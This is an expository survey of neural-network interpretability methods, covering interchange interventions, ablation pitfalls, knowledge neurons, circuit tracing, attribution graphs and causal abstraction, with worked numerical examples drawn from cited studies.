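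The calculation attributes the effect of every difference between the two inputs to the concept. "Man" differs from "nurse" in gender, but only "nurse" names an occupation. A neuron that responds to occupations could transmit part of the shift, and the test would count that part as an effect of gender. Comparing "The man said that" with "The woman said that" would isolate gender better, but it would no longer test the stereotype about nurses.

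In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) describe a network trained on coloured handwritten digits, in which every 0 is red and every 1 is blue. Swapping a neuron's activation between a red 0 and a blue 1 can't reveal whether the neuron carries shape or colour. Testing for colour takes a pair that differs only in colour, such as a red 0 and a blue 0. If swapping the activation between those two changes the network's answer, colour explains at least part of the effect. Such pairs are harder to make from photographs, and Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili note that measuring a concept's causal effect this way takes highly controllable data or a very accurate image generator.

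Text is easier to edit, and linguists have collected many suitable pairs. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses pairs of factual prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The prompts are matched for entity type and number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart at the same position.

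Even a perfect set of pairs shows only that the concept can affect the decision, not that it is necessary or sufficient for it. For example, fever might make a network more likely to diagnose flu, even though the network diagnoses flu in some patients without fever and gives some patients with fever another diagnosis.

### Testing GPT-4's labels in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions for six concepts that cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's neuron labels, or 27%. They wrote two tasks for each concept.

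| Concept | Share of labels | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb into the past tense; tell transitive verbs from intransitive ones |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; recall a politician's position |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Match the tense to "yesterday"; name the next day |
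| Plurals | 0.1% | Match a verb to its subject; match a pronoun to its noun |

For each task they chose at least 30 words that GPT-2 XL handled correctly and formed 256 random pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model ran on a base prompt $b$ while a set of neurons $A$ took its activations from a source prompt $s$. With $M$ for the model's answer, interchange intervention accuracy is the share of the $n$ pairs on which the swap produces the source prompt's answer:

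$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\big[M_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b) = M(s)\big].$$

If the base prompt is a question about Canada's capital and the source prompt is a question about Italy's, the swap succeeds when the model outputs "Rome". The test is a simple case of causal abstraction, which compares a network with a smaller causal model.

They ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of increasing shares of them, from the top 1% to all. One ranking was random, and another used the scores of GPT-4's labels for the concept. The third placed neurons higher if they were highly active on the concept's words in the test prompts and not on other words. They swapped activations at the concept's word in the first half of the network and at the last token in the second half.

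On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones, so the labels would have been little help in deciding which weights to edit. Number neurons had more effect than random ones, but did far worse than neurons chosen by correlation. The weak effects are not surprising, given the labels' low precision and recall reported earlier.

The correlation ranking had an unfair advantage because it used the test prompts, whereas GPT-4 had written its labels from other text. Its success shows that more effective neurons existed, but not that an auditor would have found them in advance. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, the best 20% of neurons, about 1,280 of the MLP's 6,400, accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swapping whole MLPs had an effect only when several consecutive ones were swapped together. Huang and colleagues found no task on which a single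 neuron changed the behaviour.

Interchange intervention accuracy ignores effects too small to change the answer, so the neuron with a 5% share in the earlier example would score zero. The score can also be too high. When the only options are "he" and "she", random pairs will often share an answer, and the swap then counts as a success even if it has no effect. The comparison with random neurons therefore matters more than the raw percentage.

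### Neurons that stand in for each other

Suppose a network's output is $\max(a, b)$, where neurons $a$ and $b$ are both 1 when a picture contains a dog and both 0 when it doesn't. On a picture of a dog, the output stays 1 if we set only $a$ to zero, since $\max(0, 1) = 1$, or only $b$, since $\max(1, 0) = 1$. Each neuron therefore looks useless when ablated alone, but setting both to zero changes the output to 0.

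Swapping in the other direction makes $a$ appear responsible for the whole effect. On a picture without a dog, giving $a$ its activation from a dog picture raises the output from 0 to 1. With $\min(a, b)$, the results of the two swaps are reversed.

| Output | One neuron swapped in, no dog present | One neuron swapped out, dog present |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(a, b)$ | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 |
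| $\min(a, b)$ | Stays at 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |

A tester who only removes activations will miss both neurons in the first network, and one who only inserts them will miss both in the second. Testers can spot this risk by comparing the direct and indirect effects. For $\max(a, b)$ both effects are 1, so they add up to twice the total effect, and for $\min(a, b)$ both are 0.

Finding backups by trial and error takes many tests, since a layer of 6,400 neurons contains about 20 million pairs. There is good evidence that large models have backups, at least at the level of layers. Hochman and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B process a name before recalling a fact about it. They passed the name's representation through a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers activations from the counterfactual prompt. They then searched for sets of layers in which every layer was needed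 to produce the right answer. For most facts, they found at least one alternative to the set the model normally uses, and it was usually longer and deeper in the network. This makes backup neurons likely, but the experiment didn't test individual neurons.

### Later layers that compensate

In the $\max$ example, $b$ has the same activation whether or not $a$ is present. In a real model, later parts can also change their activations after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly removes units during training and might have explained the compensation.

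Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. A head's direct effect here is the amount that its own output adds to the right token's logit. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

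Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the smaller factor $S'$ amplifies everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the logit is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the same head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale can therefore hide more than half of the head's contribution, even when no other component changes its behaviour.

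A tester can check whether later components compensate for the ablation by repeating it with all of them, including the normalisation factors, fixed at their original values. If the logit falls much further than in the ordinary run, they were compensating. But fixing these components also blocks any effect the neuron has on the logit through later layers, so the tester should use both runs.

### Activations that no input produces

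Setting a neuron to zero may give it a value it never has in ordinary use. An interchange intervention uses a real activation, but can still combine it unnaturally with the activations of other neurons. For example, one neuron may have its value for 2000 while its neighbours have theirs for 2023. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) warn in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that direct interventions can break the correlations between activations and create states that no input could produce, so the output may be misleading. They instead intervened on the features of an autoencoder, expecting it to preserve those correlations.

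Using the neuron's average activation doesn't always solve the problem. Yavuz's experiment with capital cities suggested that zero was the worse choice, because it removed a constant signal the model relied on. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing neurons in image classifiers at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that the average may be a value the neuron rarely or never takes. For example, a neuron that is usually 0 and occasionally 10 might have an average of 1. A result that appears under only one kind of replacement is therefore less trustworthy.

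### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to question whether neurons with clear meanings matter more than others. They measured how strongly a neuron prefers one class of picture:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on the others. A neuron with averages of 4 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.6. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from ablating a neuron. In a network that classified small photographs the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective neurons tended to do less damage.

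That measured damage to the whole network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* responded with results for separate classes. Removing a neuron that responded to beds from a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, losing 23 points on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Selective neurons did tend to matter more when damage was measured by the worst-hit class.

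Looking only at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since some class will usually do worse by chance. Reassuringly, the damaged classes matched what the neurons responded to, but the relationship may not be strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reported a correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22 between selectivity and the largest loss for any class, and found that many highly selective neurons were unimportant.

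Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that single-neuron ablation can also miss duplicated information. In earlier work they review, ablating neurons one at a time suggested that selectivity didn't matter, while ablating them cumulatively suggested that it helped. They instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. One network kept its accuracy when selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2% when selectivity was almost eliminated. Another network's accuracy rose by more than 2% with less selectivity. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

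A network can thus do well without selective neurons, but one that has already learned them may still depend on them. That dependence may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating these neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later. The more important limitation for someone using neuron labels is that these studies measured selectivity for classes. A wheel detector responds to many kinds of vehicle, so a precise label for it can be accurate even if its class selectivity is low.

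### Knowledge neurons

Another long dispute concerns whether single neurons store facts. The BERT experiment with statements such as "Rome is the capital of ___" comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its real value $\bar a_i$ and adding up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

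$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha .$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons with high attribution scores across many wordings of a fact, about four per fact. Setting these "knowledge neurons" to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for high activation changed the probability by less than 2%.

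The first of these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dai and colleagues selected neurons largely for the property that the suppression test measured. The integral, as defined in the formula, equals $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, which is the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. Doubling the activations and rewriting the neurons' output vectors to replace one fact with another were more independent tests. The rewriting succeeded 34.4% of the time, against 0% for random neurons.

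Niu and colleagues applied the same procedure to grammar and found equally concentrated neurons. The procedure identified the same BERT neuron for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Suppressing this neuron made plural determiners less likely, but also "scattered", which often accompanies plurals but is grammatical without them ("scattered rioting"). The obvious label, "plural", therefore didn't correctly describe the neuron's effect. A control with words like "scattered" can distinguish an effect on the grammatical concept from an effect on words that merely tend to occur with it.

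Suppressing such neurons also changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between correct and incorrect forms. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. They found similar limits in ROME, an editing method that changes MLP weights. After ROME was used to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when it completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa".

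In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) set to zero the 20 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP with the highest attribution scores for a fact. This unexpectedly raised the right answer's probability, by 8 percentage points on average. Eight of the neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 unrelated prompts, which suggests that they don't store particular facts. Balogh argues that they adjust predictions in general, often towards common words such as "the", and that the attribution method measures influence rather than storage. Each score describes a single neuron, so removing 20 together can have a very different effect. The experiment covers only one layer of a small model.

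More recent evidence supports a causal role for some single neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about it. They tested one candidate neuron for each of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test.

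A second experiment replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average representation of all the entities, and then activated one entity's neuron. On questions the model could answer with the real name, its top five predictions included the right answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when another entity's neuron was activated instead.

These effects are much stronger than those Huang and colleagues found, and another study has found a single neuron that flips answers in Llama. The studies differ in model, task and how the researchers chose the neurons. Yona and colleagues searched for neurons with stable responses to an entity instead of relying on labels. Their results still need some caution because multiplying an activation by −3 may push it far outside its normal range. They also chose the strength of the second intervention separately for each entity, which probably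 inflates the success rate. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tried.

### What a positive or negative result supports

Suppose swapping a "years" neuron's activation between matched prompts reproduces 60% of the total effect of changing the year on the answer, while swapping random neurons with similar activations reproduces 1%. This would show that, on prompts like these, changing the year affects the answer partly through this neuron. It wouldn't show that the neuron is necessary, because another component might take over if it were removed. It also wouldn't show that the neuron transmits the whole year, since it might transmit only the final digit. The tester could check this with pairs that change the century but not the final digit. If the neuron was picked as the best of 6,400, it also needs testing on new pairs, because picking the top scorer favors neurons that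 scored well partly by chance.

A tester who finds no effect should report how large an effect the test could have missed. If none of 256 swaps changes the answer, the tester can be 95% confident that swaps would change it in less than about 1.2% of similar pairs. Each swap could still shift the preference by 0.2 without changing the answer, so the tester should also report the shift for each pair, not just the average.

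If swapping the neuron's value in either direction hardly changes the preference on any pair, whether later components are frozen or free, the concept probably doesn't reach this output through this neuron alone. It may still reach the output through a group that includes the neuron. For example, if an output follows the majority of three neurons that normally agree, swapping any one of them has no effect in either direction, but swapping two changes the output.

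## Tracing a path from the input to the decision

A model has too many groups of neurons to test them all. Circuit tracing instead uses gradients to estimate at once how much every unit affects an output. It keeps the units with the largest estimated effects and works out how strongly they influence one another. The result is a circuit, a small set of units and connections that should account for one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that descriptions of features treat each activation vector in isolation, while a circuit also describes how units in different layers act together.

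### Building a circuit

Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In the same study, they traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using a five-step procedure.

1. Choose a behaviour and a score for it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) advises picking a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one involves a mix of circuits. For subject-verb agreement, the score $m$ is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, such as "are" minus "is" after "The parents".
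2. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the score.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions.
4. Estimate how much each of these neurons contributes to the activation of the others.
5. Set all the other neurons to their average activations and check whether the behaviour survives.

A neuron counts separately at each token, since it may do one job at "Dallas" and another at the end of the question.

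For the second step, they take an input $x$ and a matched input $x'$, such as "The parent", and calculate

$$\text{contribution}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

If there is no matched input, they use zero in place of $a_i(x')$. The gradient describes only very small changes, so estimates based on it can be badly wrong for large ones. A common correction, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points, as the attribution scores for knowledge neurons do. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which changes how the gradient passes through each nonlinear operation.

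Llama's MLPs use a nonlinearity that multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$ the factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gives it a credit of 2.18, which is more than the whole output. RelP treats the factor as a constant, so the input gets a credit of exactly 1.76. Where the network multiplies two activations, RelP halves the gradient. If the activations are 2 and 3, each gets credit for 3 of the product of 6, rather than all 6. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. These changes affect only the estimates, since the ablations in the last step use the original model.

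The weight of a connection is the product of two of these estimates. If a neuron contributes 2.0 to the score and 30% of its activation comes from an earlier neuron, the connection between them has a weight of 0.6.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The last step produces two numbers. Let $m(M)$ be the average score of the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every candidate neuron ablated, $m(C)$ the score with only the circuit kept, and $m(\bar C)$ the score with only the circuit ablated. Then

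$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness value means a more complete circuit. Suppose the model's preference for the right verb is 4.0 when it is intact and 0 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still gives a preference of 1.0, the circuit's completeness is 0.25, which means that neurons outside the circuit can produce part of the preference.

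The networks $\max(a, b)$ and $\min(a, b)$ from the previous section show why both numbers are necessary. Suppose the input is a picture of a dog, so both neurons are 1, and the circuit contains only $a$. For $\max(a, b)$, keeping only $a$ preserves the whole output, so faithfulness is a perfect 1. But removing $a$ also leaves the output unchanged, so completeness is 1, the worst possible value, which reveals that the circuit is missing the backup neuron $b$. For $\min(a, b)$, removing $a$ reduces the output to 0, so completeness is a perfect 0. Keeping only $a$ also gives an output of 0, so faithfulness is 0, which reveals that $b$ is missing.

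Both scores are averages, so they can hide large errors on individual sentences. If the intact model has a preference of 4 on every sentence, a circuit that gives 8 on half of them and 0 on the other half still has a faithfulness of 1.

### How many neurons agreement needs

On four kinds of agreement sentence, Arora and colleagues chose circuits using 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others. With integrated gradients, at similar scores, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. An MLP activation belongs to a single neuron. An MLP output is one coordinate of the vector the layer adds to the residual stream, so it mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Circuit researchers had often used outputs when comparing "neurons" with learned features, which probably made neurons look much worse than they are.

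With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is roughly one in 2,300 of the approximately 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same quality. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, which a circuit of autoencoder features may need to include as an extra unit.

This is good evidence that a small group of neurons can control a simple behaviour, but the circuit is harder to read than you might expect from 200 neurons. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections, starting from the 1,000 strongest neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. The sentences also follow fixed templates. An agreement circuit for ordinary prose might need more neurons, because the subject can appear in many more positions.

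### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model writes only the answer, so a reader can't tell whether it used the intermediate step. Arora and colleagues traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum, which left 257 neurons. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

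| Group | Neurons | Example of what the neurons respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that call for a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Changing the sixth, the "state" group, left the top answer the same.

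The result for the Texas group is fairly strong evidence for the intermediate step. If the model had simply memorised that questions about Dallas lead to Austin, we wouldn't expect suppressing Texas neurons to produce another state's capital. But the experimenters chose the factor separately for each group, so the result needs the same caution as the experiments of Yona and colleagues. The test also doesn't show that the 23 neurons are enough to answer the question. The other 234 neurons passed the same threshold, and a faithfulness score for the 23 alone would show how much the diagram leaves out.

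Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions of this kind. The neuron's automatic description, "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", covers where it activates but not its effect on the output. The circuit shows that the neuron makes the model name a capital.

### Attribution graphs from learned features

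The groups match those Anthropic's researchers had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents their method and describes a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one, whereas an ordinary transcoder feature contributes only to the MLP output at its own layer.

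The researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoder. In an 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier text may be higher. To study a single prompt, the researchers added the transcoder's errors back in and held the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

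With those values fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them. The input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. If edges of 3.0, 1.5 and −0.5 lead to a feature, its input is 4.0, and the first edge is the largest reason for its activation. The resulting attribution graph also has nodes for the words of the prompt, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. No edges lead into an error node, so any path that reaches one stops there without an explanation.

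Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, and it then typically explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

One graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path finds the last digit from 6 and 9, while other paths estimate the approximate size of the sum. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if another path supplies it, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By that logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The results therefore support the existence of separate paths more strongly than they support this explanation of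 how the last-digit path works.

### Whether the graph matches the model

The replacement model can match the original model's output on one prompt and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long path needs more checking than a short one.

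Cross-layer features make paths shorter, sometimes by hiding steps. In one comparison, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can't show Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn, as the longer graph did, even if the original model does this.

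The two groups disagree about whether learned features are worth training. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but their comparison set every neuron below a certain activation to zero. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had tried the same gradient-based tracing on ordinary neurons. Their results on agreement and state capitals suggest that researchers should try neurons first. These tasks are simple, though, and a fair comparison would run both methods on the same model and prompts, including prompts that need longer reasoning.

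Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tools that let anyone make attribution graphs for popular open models. It describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features and words rather than errors, so a high score is good. A typical cross-layer graph scored 0.80 before pruning. This doesn't mean that removing its features would remove 80% of the behaviour.

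### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

A graph with hundreds of units takes a researcher a long time to interpret. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this interpretation, starting from the neuron circuits described above. For each neuron, the system calculates an attribution profile, which records how much each word in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

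The profile includes distant words, which matter because the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A label based on the words just before an activation could therefore miss the activation's cause in most layers. Neurons can also affect predictions made at later tokens. In more than half of cases, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token.

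ADAG groups neurons whose input and output profiles are both similar. It sets negative similarities to zero, then combines the input similarity $p$ and the output similarity $q$ using their harmonic mean, $2pq/(p+q)$. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0 get a combined score of 0, where an ordinary average would give 0.45. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. A language model then describes each group's input and output profiles separately, and a simulator tests how well each description predicts the contributions.

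On the hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions did about as well as an expert's for inputs (an average correlation of 0.774 against 0.779) and better for outputs (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts as scored by the same kind of test. The automatic groups also reproduced the main result. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Silencing the group for the first token of a capital city made "Texas" the top answer. Most of the other groups had little effect when silenced individually.

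A more practical test used a prompt that sometimes makes the model tell a user to take five leftover pills at once. The unaltered model gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Silencing a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests. But silencing the neurons labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and silencing those labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. The tracing found neurons that affect the advice, but a reader couldn't have relied on their labels to predict whether silencing them would make harmful advice more or less common.

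### Testing a whole algorithm

A circuit diagram usually comes with an explanation of what each part computes. Causal abstraction is a stricter way to test that explanation. The researcher writes it as an algorithm with named intermediate variables and specifies which part of the network holds each one. Swapping a value in the network must then have the same result as swapping the corresponding value in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the central idea as the network and the algorithm having "the same counterfactual behavior".

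For a two-digit sum, the algorithm might add the last digits, set a variable called "carry" to 1 if they total more than 9, and add the carry to the tens. In 27 + 64 = 91 the carry is 1, and in 18 + 11 = 29 it is 0. If we give the first sum the carry from the second, the algorithm outputs 81. A network that implements the algorithm must also output 81 when we replace the activations that hold the first sum's carry with those from the second. This prediction is demanding because neither sum normally gives 81. Copying over everything about the second sum would give 29.

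Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example in which the variable belongs to a pair of neurons. The task is to decide whether two pairs of binary inputs agree on being equal or unequal:

$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4).$$

The network's first two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Accurate labels for them would be "the first input is larger" and "the second input is larger". The variable "the first two inputs are equal" is true when both neurons output zero.

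For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the answer is "false" because the first pair is equal and the second isn't. To make the first pair count as unequal, we swap in activations from an input that begins 0, 1, where the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1. Swapping only the first neuron changes nothing, because it was already 0. Swapping both makes the first pair count as unequal, like the second, so the answer becomes "true", as the algorithm predicts. Someone who tested neurons one at a time, starting with the first, would have missed the variable.

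A variable's location needs its own definition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between the two models under all corresponding interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. The stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own set of neurons, with no neuron in two sets. This definition fits the example above, but not a layer that stores several variables in the same neurons.

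### Searching for the right directions

In distributed alignment search, the variable can be a direction instead of a set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that a tester already knows how to read a network's inputs and outputs, but has to discover how it represents the intermediate variables. The search learns a rotation $R$ of the layer's activations. If $h_b$ is the layer's activation vector on the base input and $h_s$ its vector on the source input, the swap produces

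$$h' = h_b + R^{\top} P R\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where $P$ keeps only the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable. Training adjusts $R$ until as many swaps as possible give the output that the algorithm predicts. The final score is the share of successes on new pairs, a more general form of the interchange intervention accuracy that Huang and colleagues used.

Rotating the activations of the two imaginary "years" neurons by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to their difference and another proportional to their sum. Only the difference changes between past and future, so swapping that coordinate changes the tense and leaves the sum alone. The method can therefore test a concept missing from both neurons' labels. But it also searches for whatever makes the swaps succeed, which has led to several objections.

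### When several algorithms pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has only one correct explanation, as researchers often imply. They used networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They then started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

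Such readings can conflict. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are true. Treating everything above 0.5 as "true" makes the neuron an OR gate, while a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The activations alone give no reason to prefer either threshold.

The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

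One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two algorithms predict the same answers and the same effects of every intervention an auditor might make, choosing between them may not matter. The choice matters a lot if they agree only on the tests run so far. Ignoring small amounts of noise, XOR has four possible inputs and so only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, which gives few chances to tell two algorithms apart. A task with thousands of distinct inputs could rule out many more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but reasonably ask for evidence that the problem disappears there. They don't think choosing the smallest circuit solves it, because one extra neuron is a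 poor reason to reject a different explanation.

### When any algorithm passes

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a stronger objection. Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible mapping. They proved that without a limit on the mapping, any algorithm can pass the test on any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that some activation in each layer can produce every possible output. In effect, the mapping can work like a lookup table. The activations are enough to identify the base and source inputs, which determine the algorithm's answer, and the table then gives an activation that produces this answer.

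They then trained such mappings on Pythia language models for the task of completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a complex enough mapping, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. So a perfect score isn't evidence of how the model works if the mapping is powerful enough to solve the task itself.

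Philosophers dealt with a similar problem long before language models existed. Geiger and colleagues recount that early philosophers of computation thought a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped onto those of the computation. Many philosophers came to see this as too permissive because of "triviality arguments". Geiger and colleagues suggest judging mappings by how well they generalise and predict.

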